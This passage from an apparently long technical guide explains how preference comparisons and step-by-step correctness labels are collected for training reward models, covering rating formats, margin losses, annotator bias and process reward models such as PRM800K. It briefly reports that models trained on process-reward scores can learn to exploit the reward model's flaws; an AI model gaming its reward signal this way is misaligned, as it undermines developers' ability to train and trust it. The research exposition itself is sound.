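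The two companies also differed on which pairs are most useful. Meta held that the reward model's accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving its assistant. Bai and colleagues hoped that comparisons between very good responses would teach the reward model subtler distinctions and make further data more valuable. If Meta is right, a developer with a strong model should look for pairs that differ more in quality, even if some of the responses are weaker.

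### Models that answer alike

Responses can also be too similar in the values they express, and a better model doesn't fix that. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* measured this problem with a survey of 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants each saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to their mother, and chose one of four responses for each one.

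Most of the response sets varied along one of two dimensions, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey:

- **Traditional or secular-rational:** Religion and established beliefs, as opposed to reason and social change.
- **Survival or self-expression:** Economic and physical security, as opposed to individual autonomy.

In each set, two responses leaned toward opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers averaged each person's choices into a score on each of the two dimensions. People's scores varied widely within every country, though most were near the middle.

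The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models and had GPT-4o judge the values in their answers. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores were within the models' range. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

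The 41% figure describes people's average scores, not how often they would have liked a model's answer. It also excludes every choice of Llama's default response, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks if many people were happy with the default.

More important for preference data, 60% to 80% of sets of four responses from the same model included none that expressed traditional values or none that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because responses can be worded differently and still express the same values.

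The researchers had more success when they asked one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The table shows how often a set of four had at least one response with the given value, averaged across models.

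| Value | Four separate samples | Four deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

The instruction didn't name either value, so the models could already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

To find out whether this affects training, the researchers built three versions of a dataset from the same prompts. The first had separate samples from one Llama model, the second had responses from 21 models, and the third had deliberately different responses from the same Llama model. GPT-4o then chose whichever response better fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on those choices. Models trained on either of the first two versions beat the originals on that value only about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on the third did so about 70% to 90% of the time. The third version also improved training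 toward secular-rational and self-expression values, since a model can't learn to prefer a value from a comparison in which both responses already express it.

This is strong evidence that the choice of responses limits what a model can learn, and that adding more models may not help. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results. Asking for variety also conflicts with on-policy collection, since the model would rarely give some of these answers unless asked. Community Alignment compromised by opening each conversation with three deliberately different responses and one default response.

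The two dimensions leave out a lot, including accuracy, humor and length, and a participant may have picked a traditional answer because it was better written. The researchers chose the dimensions after a smaller study with about 200 people per country, and acknowledge that they may have missed other important values. On these everyday prompts, the dimensions also explained little of the difference between countries, and most of the variation was among people within the same country. The researchers used the dimensions as a minimum test because they reasoned that a dataset that can't capture these broad differences is unlikely to capture finer ones.

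### Letting an algorithm choose the pair

A developer can also generate many responses and use an algorithm to pick two worth showing to an annotator. This is called active selection. It requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which developers usually get by training several small scoring networks and measuring how much their scores differ.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2, give or take 0.5, response B a score of 1.5, give or take 1.5, and response C a score of 0, give or take 0.5. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these ranges into a lowest and highest plausible chance that the first response in each pair would win:

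| Pair | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 18% | 92% |
| B against C | 38% | 97% |
| A against C | 73% | 95% |

An algorithm that selects the pair with the most uncertain result would choose A against B, because that pair has the widest range. One that selects for a large possible gap in quality would choose B against C, because that pair's range has the highest upper limit.

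*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches using responses from 30 models. The two methods that looked for large gaps between responses did best, and matched or beat standard methods with as little as one-sixth of the labeled data. This fits Meta's view that clear differences matter most. The paper also tested a method that needs no labels. It pairs a large model's response with a tiny model's and assumes the large model's is better. This method worked for DPO but not for training reward models.

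Asghari and colleagues reported a larger reduction in the number of choices needed. Their system updated the assistant and the reward model after every 64 choices and used uncertainty to select pairs. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 choices between the starting model's responses. Pair selection explains only part of this tenfold reduction, because the frequent updates and a change to the training formula also contributed. The researchers estimated that earlier methods achieved two- to fivefold reductions. They also forecast a 1,000-fold reduction at a million choices by extrapolating from their results.

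Other results are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method that selects first for the model's uncertainty and then for the gap in predicted reward, and found that it had little advantage over random selection with the same number of labels. The researchers suggest that a modern model's own responses may already be informative enough that choosing among them adds little. The selection rule may matter too. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that many methods borrow rules from classical experimental design that don't suit preferences. Their own algorithms used labels more efficiently on existing preference datasets.

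The largest savings may not carry over to human annotators. Melikidze and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and Asghari and colleagues simulated people with a reward model whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Real annotators get tired and disagree for reasons the formula doesn't describe. A developer that receives labels from a vendor once a week also can't update its models after every 64 choices. At $5 per comparison, though, even halving a set of 100,000 labels would save $250,000, before subtracting the cost of generating and scoring the extra responses.

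## Rating scales and interfaces

An annotator comparing two drafts of a wedding speech may think that B is slightly better, that both are too long and that A gets the groom's name wrong. If the interface only allows a choice between A and B, the dataset records only that the annotator preferred B. Developers can ask for more detail, but every extra question takes time, and the usual training methods don't use many of the answers.

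| Format | What the annotator records | What training usually uses | What the model doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | The winner | How close the two were, or whether both were bad |
| Choice with ties | A, B or "equal" | The winner, if there is one | Which responses are equally good |
| Strength scale | The winner and how much better it is | The winner, sometimes with more emphasis on strong preferences | Anything from weak preferences, if the developer drops them |
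| Full ranking | An order of several responses | Every pair in the order | The distance between one rank and the next |
| Score for each response | A number, such as 1 to 7 | The number, as a target to predict | Differences too small for the scale |
| Scores for separate qualities | Numbers for correctness, verbosity and so on | All the numbers, or only the one for helpfulness | How the annotator weighed the qualities |
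| Marked spans | The words that are wrong or harmful | A penalty for those words, if the method allows one | How good the response is overall |
| Written reason | A sentence or more | Often nothing | Why the response won |
| Edited answer | An improved version | The edited version, ranked above the original | Why the annotator made each change |

### InstructGPT's two screens

Ouyang and colleagues published screenshots of a tool that combined several of these formats. The first screen shows the user's instruction on the left and one response on the right. The annotator scores the response from 1 to 7 for overall quality, then answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, contains violent content or gives harmful advice. After doing this for every response, the annotator ranks them all from best to worst on a second screen. OpenAI encouraged ties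 between responses of similar quality.

The reward model learned only from the order in which annotators ranked the responses. A ranking of K responses gives up to K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. OpenAI dropped tied pairs before training, so ties reduce this number. If an annotator sorts five responses into a better group of two and a worse group of three, only 6 of the 10 possible pairs remain.

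Some of the pairs are redundant, since a consistent person can sort nine responses with 19 well-chosen comparisons. A ranking also doesn't show how much better one response is than the next. The top two might be almost equally good and the third terrible, but the loss treats each step down the list the same way.

The scores on the first screen could have shown those distances, but OpenAI used them and the yes-or-no answers to evaluate its models. These ratings showed, for example, that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of tasks where it should have relied on the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Many of the other problems on the list were too rare to reveal a difference between models.

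*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses a similar sequence. Annotators first score each response individually on criteria such as factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the candidates side by side. These scores set a minimum standard, which comparisons alone can't do because one of two unsafe responses would still be preferred.

A preference between two responses doesn't show whether either is safe, so Meta also recorded the safety of each response in its safety comparisons for *Llama 2*. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed the safe one was better. When Meta also trained the reward model on the safety labels, the share of unsafe responses that the model identified rose from 73% to 90%.

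### Preference strength and the margin loss

Annotators for *Llama 2* had to choose one of two responses, then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last option combines near-ties with uncertainty, so an annotator who finds two poems equally good gives the same answer as one who can't tell which of two tax calculations is correct.

Meta used the strength ratings by adding a margin, m, to the ordinary loss:

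loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin is larger for stronger preferences and zero for the weakest. Meta tried a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0).

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator rated the chosen response significantly better and the margin for that rating is 1, the sigmoid is applied to 0 instead of 1, and the loss rises to 0.69. With a margin of 3, the loss rises to 2.13, and the gradient that pushes the two scores apart is more than three times as large as without a margin.

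Adding a margin raised overall accuracy by only about half a point. On pairs with a "significantly better" response, accuracy rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small margins and 80.7% with the large ones. The large margins slightly reduced accuracy on near-ties and pushed scores toward two extremes, which Meta warned could affect reinforcement learning. They also make scores harder to interpret, because the gap between two scores no longer translates directly into a probability of being chosen. With a margin of 3, a four-point gap gives the same loss as a one-point gap without a margin. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the dataset grew.

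Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tried multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference instead:

loss = −m log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a pair with a much better response counts three times as much as a pair with a slightly better one. On RewardBench, a test of reward models with 2,985 tasks, this version scored 92.7, while the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5. Its advantage was about the same size or a little smaller when training started from a model that could already predict helpfulness scores. Each strength rating in this dataset was an average over several annotators, which probably made it more reliable than a single annotator's rating.

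Even if the loss ignores them, strength ratings contain real information. The accuracy of Meta's safety reward model on its own test set fell steadily as preferences became weaker:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% |
| Better | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model showed the same decline when Meta trained it without a margin, so the margin didn't cause it. The safety model nearly always agreed with the annotator when only one response was safe, but it agreed just 57% of the time when both were. Its low overall agreement suggests that pairs with a clear safety difference made up only a small part of the test set.

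### Discarding weak preferences

Labels that a reward model can predict only 55% of the time look much like noise, and several developers have discarded such labels. In 2022, Anthropic dropped only its weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally. For Llama 3, Meta again offered four levels of strength but dropped the lower two, training only on pairs whose chosen response was rated "better" or "significantly better".

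Wang and colleagues filtered response pairs using several annotators' ratings, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They took the three closest ratings for each pair and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart, which removed 10% of the data. They then averaged the three ratings and discarded pairs whose average rounded to zero, which removed another 22%. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, so they would discard that pair even though two of the three annotators preferred the first response.

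Dropping near-ties can make a mild preference look strong. Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs in which one response has headings and the other doesn't. They call 60 of the pairs near-ties and choose each version in half of those. In the other 40, they clearly prefer the headings 30 times and the plain version 10 times. Across all the labels, headings win 60 times out of 100, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Without the near-ties, they win 30 times out of 40, and the gap becomes 1.10. Reinforcement learning would then reward headings much more than the full set of labels justifies.

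Discarding near-ties removes many comparisons between two good responses, so the reward model learns more about avoiding bad answers than about choosing among good ones. Keeping near-ties but giving them a small weight is a reasonable compromise, if the annotator was able to judge the pair.

### Scores, reasons and edits

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is unusual in having several kinds of judgment about the same responses. Annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of six strengths of preference and wrote down their reason. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look for small differences. Annotators could mark both responses as invalid, and the researchers excluded those judgments.

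The helpfulness scores correlated strongly with the preferences (0.90). But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale can therefore miss differences in quality between responses.

This extra detail made little difference to the reward models. One that learned to predict helpfulness scores reached 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best model trained from scratch on preferences reached 92.7. Training first on scores and then on preferences gave 93.7. Predicting all five qualities instead of helpfulness alone gave 92.4, but a developer can use the separate scores to see whether a response won because it was correct or because it was short.

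The written reasons didn't help training either. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a reason before naming the better response, and it scored 88.1. A similar model that only named the better response scored 90.0. They tested only one method, on a 2024 model. Developers can also use the reasons in other ways, for example to find guidelines that annotators have misunderstood.

An edited answer shows what the annotator wanted, which may be missing from both original responses. Annotators for Llama 3 could edit a response themselves or tell the model how to improve it. Meta ranked the edited version above the two originals, which gave three preference pairs from one comparison and one edit, but this assumes that every edit was an improvement.

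Marked spans are more precise still. If a long report contains one wrong number, an ordinary comparison can only lower the score of the whole report, while a marked span identifies the sentence to penalize. Marking spans takes more of the annotator's time, and the developer needs a training method that can reward or penalize parts of a response. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes such detailed formats as difficult and expensive to collect, so it studies the two simpler options, ratings and rankings.

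### When the format changes the answer

Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of responses from a small model called Alpaca. One group of 13 workers scored each response separately from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 saw the responses in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4, and compared the results:

| Result | Share of pairs |
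|---|---|
| Ratings and rankings gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One format gave a winner and the other a tie | 45.0% |
| The two formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results for about 60% of the pairs, but most of these mismatches involved a tie. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

Different people used each format, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between annotators. The study also compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others using the same format, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between the two formats was 63.1%. The comparison between formats uses combined verdicts, which should be more stable than one worker's, so the format may still have had an effect, but the headline figure doesn't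 measure that effect.

People's scores also seem to depend on whether they see the responses separately or together. When the researchers collected scores again with both responses on the screen, the new scores disagreed with the original ones on 58% of pairs. The format also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people compared the results directly, the rankings model improved Alpaca's win rate against an older OpenAI model by 11.2 points and the ratings model improved it by 5.3. When people scored each response instead, the rankings model improved the win rate by about 4 points and the ratings model by about 5.

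Psychologists have known about such reversals since at least 1971, when an experiment found that people may choose A over B but put a higher number on B. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. They also point out that survey answers change dramatically when people can say "I don't know", which is a reason to be careful with forced choices. When they analyzed two existing datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, although removing people also changes whose opinions count. They accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

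A newer study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), avoids the weakness in Bansal and colleagues' comparison by having the same person rank and score the same conversations, so a mismatch can't come from a change of annotator. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, talked to the same four kinds of model in four panels on one screen. They then ranked the conversations and scored each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers released the judgments, more than 67,000 in all.

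### Position and length

Kirk and colleagues also randomized the models' positions on the screen so that any preference for a particular panel wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for a model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have remembered the later response better, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second response also received the higher helpfulness score more often, by a similar margin, which fits either explanation.

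Showing the same pair in both orders would show whether the order affects the choice. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) did this with 12 language models acting as judges, and they kept their verdict only 64.8% of the time. Kirk and colleagues found that a language model simulating their participants had a stronger position bias than the participants did, so a developer can't use a simulated annotator to estimate how much the order matters to real ones. Randomizing the order is easy and prevents the bias from consistently favoring one model, though the bias still adds noise to individual labels.

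The evidence on whether people prefer longer responses is mixed. People chose the longer response in 60.2% of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*, but longer responses may have contained more useful information. Bansal and colleagues found that chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. These responses were short, which left little room for padding or extra detail.

For the original PRISM dataset, researchers asked models to stay under 50 words, partly to limit the effect of length. A word limit makes comparisons quicker and fairer, but the two models that Kirk and colleagues trained on the dataset still became wordier.

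### Interfaces that steer people

If the screen affects people's answers, a developer could design it to produce answers that suit the training method. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Players lose a point for each move, gain 1 for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. The researchers taught participants these rules, then showed them pairs of short paths and asked which was better.

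When people are asked which of two paths is better, they can sensibly judge by the score so far or by the quality of the decisions. For example, path A might spend three moves fetching a coin in the wrong direction, for a score of −2, while path B spends three moves heading for the goal, for a score of −3. A has the higher score, but B shows better decisions. A reward model built on the assumption that people judge by score will misinterpret the choices of someone who judges by decisions.

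The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the task and tried three ways of steering them toward one standard or the other:

- **Showing the numbers:** About 40 people per group saw each path's score, or a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best possible. Their choices moved toward whichever number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it.
- **Training:** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the measures and practiced with feedback. Their choices also moved toward it. When people trained on one game and then judged another, the effect lasted only for the simpler measure, the score. The researchers suspect that the harder one tired people out.
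- **Changing the question:** New wording alone shifted choices in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the task.

Showing annotators the numbers isn't practical when collecting real preference data, because a developer that could calculate the right score wouldn't need annotators. Training annotators and changing the wording are practical, but they don't always improve the result. Data from people trained to judge by decisions produced a better reward model, while data from people trained to judge by score led to comparatively poor performance.

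These experiments are good evidence that an interface can change people's recorded preferences without changing what they value, since everyone had learned the same rules. They are weaker evidence about chat, where an annotator usually judges one complete response and the two standards usually favor the same one. The distinction matters more for agents. In one attempt at booking a trip, an agent may reserve a flight for the wrong dates, while in another it reserves nothing but correctly asks about a visa. Annotators need to know whether to favor the attempt that made more progress or the one that showed better judgment.

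## Step-by-step correctness labels for reasoning

A preference comparison can't show where a response went wrong, which matters most when a model makes a mistake partway through a long chain of reasoning. In mathematics, a computer can often check the final answer without a human annotator, but that check doesn't locate the mistake either, and it accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

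*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google's AI company DeepMind, gives an example of a model reaching the correct answer despite errors in its reasoning. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It found that he uses six a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", and gave the correct answer, 12.

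Solutions with correct final answers are more likely to contain mistakes when the problems are harder. *ProcessBench* (2024) found mistakes in 3.5% of such solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% for the harder MATH set, and 51.8% for the hardest competition problems. The solutions came from older models, so current rates may differ.

Some developers have annotators label the correctness of every step in a solution. These labels train a process reward model, which scores each step instead of only the final answer.

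### OpenAI's PRM800K

The largest well-documented campaign is OpenAI's PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) describe in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. The annotators worked through Scale AI. Each first labeled the same 30 solutions, and OpenAI kept those who matched its own labels at least 75% of the time. It also mixed gold items into later batches. Annotators gave each step one of three labels:

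- **Positive:** The step is correct, follows from what came before and is a reasonable thing to try. An annotator can verify it in about 30 seconds.
- **Neutral:** The step is correct but adds nothing, for example because it repeats the problem.
- **Negative:** The step is wrong, off topic, an obvious dead end, or so badly explained that checking it takes pencil and paper.

In a small first phase, annotators rated several candidates for each step and could write their own if all were bad. For most of the project, they read a finished solution and stopped at the first step they rated negative. This took about as much work as judging a whole solution without an answer key, since an annotator has to find a mistake to know that the solution is wrong. It also made the comparison with final-answer labels fairer, because the step labels added only the location of the first mistake.

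OpenAI used its best process reward model so far to select convincing wrong solutions for labeling, meaning those with high scores but wrong final answers. Each one contained a mistake that the reward model had missed, so labeling it was likely to improve the model. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this kind of selection made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. A large reward model supplied the labels in that experiment, so the gain could differ with human annotators.

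### From step labels to a score

Suppose a shop takes 25% off an $80 jacket, then another 10% off the sale price. The correct price is $54, but a model writes the solution below. The last column shows the probability a trained process reward model might assign to each step being correct, counting neutral steps as correct.

| Step | Annotator's label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are two discounts to apply. | Neutral | 0.98 |
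| 2. A quarter of $80 is $20, so the sale price is $60. | Positive | 0.97 |
| 3. The second discount is 10% of $80, or $8. | Negative | 0.10 |
| 4. $60 minus $8 is $52. | None | 0.60 |
| 5. The jacket costs $52. | None | 0.50 |

Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is correct:

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 ≈ 0.03

A correct solution with step probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 would score 0.84. But multiplying the probabilities penalizes long solutions, so thirty steps at 0.97 each would score only 0.40. Other researchers instead use the lowest step probability, which would be 0.10 for the wrong solution and 0.95 for the correct one.

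To test the method, Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and took the one with the highest score. This gave a correct answer 78.2% of the time with the process reward model and 72.4% with a reward model trained only on final answers, while choosing the most common answer was right 69.6% of the time. The final-answer model had about ten times as many training solutions, but they weren't selected for convincing errors. In a smaller test where the training solutions were identical, step labels still gave better results at every dataset size, though these labels came from the large reward model.

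### Why an earlier study found less benefit

Uesato and colleagues had compared the same two kinds of label six months earlier on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They tested 91 candidate labelers and accepted the 21 who found the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. After discarding unreliable work, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

In one experiment, reward models were used to choose among 96 solutions per problem. The chosen solution's final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time when the reward model was trained on step labels and 14.8% when it was trained on final-answer labels. Among chosen solutions with correct answers, 3.5% contained a reasoning error with step labels and 4.4% with final-answer labels, but the annotators disagreed too much for that difference to be meaningful.

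Models trained without a reward model differed more in how often their reasoning was faulty. A model trained only to reach correct answers had about the same final-answer error as one trained to imitate written solutions (23.5% and 22.3%). But 19.8% of the first model's correct answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues. They think the number of labels explains most of the apparent conflict, because in their own experiments a few step labels did about as well as many final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues' easier problems probably mattered too, because if bad reasoning rarely produces the right answer, checking the answer is almost as good as checking the steps. Their final-answer reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of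 the time but with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time, so it had apparently learned to recognize good steps without any step labels.

### Why step labels are disputed

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step that contained false information or that the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution. OpenAI's negative label covers more, so the same step can get different labels in the two projects.

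Some steps are correct but don't help solve the problem, such as converting $80 to 8,000 cents before doing anything else. Uesato and colleagues' rule accepts this conversion, while OpenAI's annotators would probably label it neutral. OpenAI's instructions discuss a solution that looks for the last digit of 2 to the power of 10,000 by listing smaller powers of two. The first few lines are positive because they reveal a pattern, but at some point listing more powers stops helping. The instructions let annotators switch to neutral anywhere from the sixth power to the tenth.

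**Errors corrected later.** Suppose the model adds a sixth step, in which it says the second discount should apply to $60 and corrects its answer to $54. An annotator who stops at step 3 gives no credit for the correction, although a developer may want a model to catch its own mistakes. Step 4 is also hard to label, because its arithmetic is correct but uses a wrong number. Uesato and colleagues treated everything after the first major mistake as incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses only the position of the first error because later labels are ambiguous.

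**Steps beyond the annotator's skill.** OpenAI's 30-second rule lets annotators label steps they can't follow, but a correct step can then get a negative label because it is tersely written. The label therefore measures readability as well as correctness, which may be desirable for a tutor but less so for a system meant to do advanced mathematics.

Annotators also find errors less reliably when the final answer is right, even though step labels are meant to catch errors in those solutions. In Uesato and colleagues' training data, annotators agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. They agreed 87% of the time on whether solutions with correct answers had sound reasoning throughout, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of those solutions were sound, so two annotators would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance.

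Labeling steps is slow even when the reasoning isn't advanced. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of logic and science problems, annotators took about ten minutes per item and earned $2 for each, or $12 an hour. At $30 an hour, each item would cost $5, as much as the chat comparison priced earlier. Harder mathematics requires specialists. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), the vendor Turing supplied mathematicians, most with advanced degrees, who had official solutions to consult. The first labels then went through three rounds of review, and the project took more than 500 hours.

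### Labels from sampled continuations

A developer that knows the correct final answer can generate step labels without annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model continue a solution several times from each step and checked how often it reached the correct answer. A step's "hard" label is "correct" if any continuation reaches that answer, and its "soft" label is the share of continuations that do.

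Suppose the model continues the jacket solution eight times from step 3. Six continuations give $52, but two fix the mistake and give $54. The soft label is 0.25, and the hard label marks the step as correct, although it is wrong. Conversely, if the model is too weak to finish the problem from step 2, that correct step gets a label of 0.

*Math-Shepherd* checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations from a large model. Accuracy fell with more continuations, probably because more attempts give more chances to recover from a bad step. The labels in the full dataset may be less accurate because they used eight continuations from a much smaller model, and over half of the solutions were to the harder MATH problems. Even so, a reward model trained on this dataset chose correct answers to MATH problems more often than one trained on PRM800K.

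Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team found a serious weakness in this method. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that continuations measure a solution's chance of eventually succeeding, not whether the current step is correct. They trained reward models on labels from people, from a language model acting as a judge, and from sampled continuations, then tested them in two ways:

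| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Correct answer chosen from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

F1 is high only if a model both finds the errors in faulty solutions and accepts sound ones. The human labels had clearly the best F1, with the least data. In the last column, the methods score almost the same, and all of them did worse than choosing the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. *Math-Shepherd* tested its labels by how often the chosen answer was correct, so it could easily have missed the weakness that F1 reveals. On solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning, the model trained on PRM800K found the error 38.2%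 of the time, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data.

PRM800K's advantage may come partly from its carefully chosen solutions. But the judge and Qwen's continuations were used to label the same solutions, so the gap between these two methods must come from the labels.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the continuations gave the same location for the error, about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on these solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final model of the same size as those in the table reached an F1 of 73.5, well above the model trained on PRM800K. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model not specially trained as a reward model, reached 87.9. By early 2025, developers no longer needed human step labels to get a model that was good at finding errors in this kind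 of mathematics.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that labels made by sampling depend heavily on which model writes the continuations, and that wrong steps look correct when that model reflects on its work and repairs them later.

### Practice in 2026

Step labels still usually come from people, sampled continuations or language model judges, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). Published projects now often have people build tests or check automatic labels rather than label a whole training set. For *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a language model labeled the steps of data-analysis agents on a three-level scale. The researchers compared 100 of its labels with experts' judgments and found that 86 were correct.

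Developers also have reasons to rely less on step scores in training. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a process reward model's scores can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one remedy for programming, which is to reward good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) notes that process reward models also struggle outside mathematics, especially with common sense.

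Written proofs still need a lot of human checking because they often have no final answer to compare. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts independently graded 48 solutions from 0 to 7 against an official marking scheme, then agreed on one grade for each. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) used five experts. Two of them independently graded more than 40% of the solutions, and they discussed any grades more than a point apart.

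Annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also saw language models' guesses about where a proof first failed, and were told not to trust them by default. The guesses may save time, but they could also draw an annotator's attention to the wrong line. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) had people review a random 20% of an automatic checker's verdicts, and accepted the rest if the reviewers disagreed with the checker on at most 20% of that sample. That is a loose standard for comparing models with similar scores.

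For agents, a step is an action such as a click or a search, and it may have effects that a later step can't undo. Two experts labeled every step for *AgentProcessBench* (2026) and agreed 89.1% of the time (kappa 0.77), but they had more difficulty with open-ended tasks. Three annotators reached a kappa of 0.84 on 2,264 computer actions for *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026). Uninformative actions, such as waiting or clicking on empty space, had already been removed. The annotators judged whether each action was aligned with the task, which may be easier than judging whether it was a good move.

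It is usually easier to judge whether an agent finished a task than how well it carried out the steps. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that automatic verifiers consistently agreed with people less about the process than about the outcome.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) offers a way to record errors that an agent later notices. Ten graduate students marked the step that caused each failure and the step at which the agent first acknowledged it, if it did. This lets a developer distinguish an agent that notices a wrong date two clicks later from one that books the flight without noticing. When two students judged the same recording, they agreed 89% to 99% of the time on whether the agent had completed the task. The published figures don't cover agreement on which step caused the failure, which is probably harder to judge.

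## Pay, time pressure, fatigue and cheating

An annotator who earns $5 per comparison makes $30 an hour by spending ten minutes on each one, and $60 an hour by spending five. The annotator might have used the other five minutes to check a date or read the second half of a long answer. A hurried label looks the same as a careful one in the finished dataset. An hourly wage removes this reward for speed but lets people work slowly at the buyer's expense, so vendors that pay by the hour often set time targets.

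### Pay per task and pay per hour

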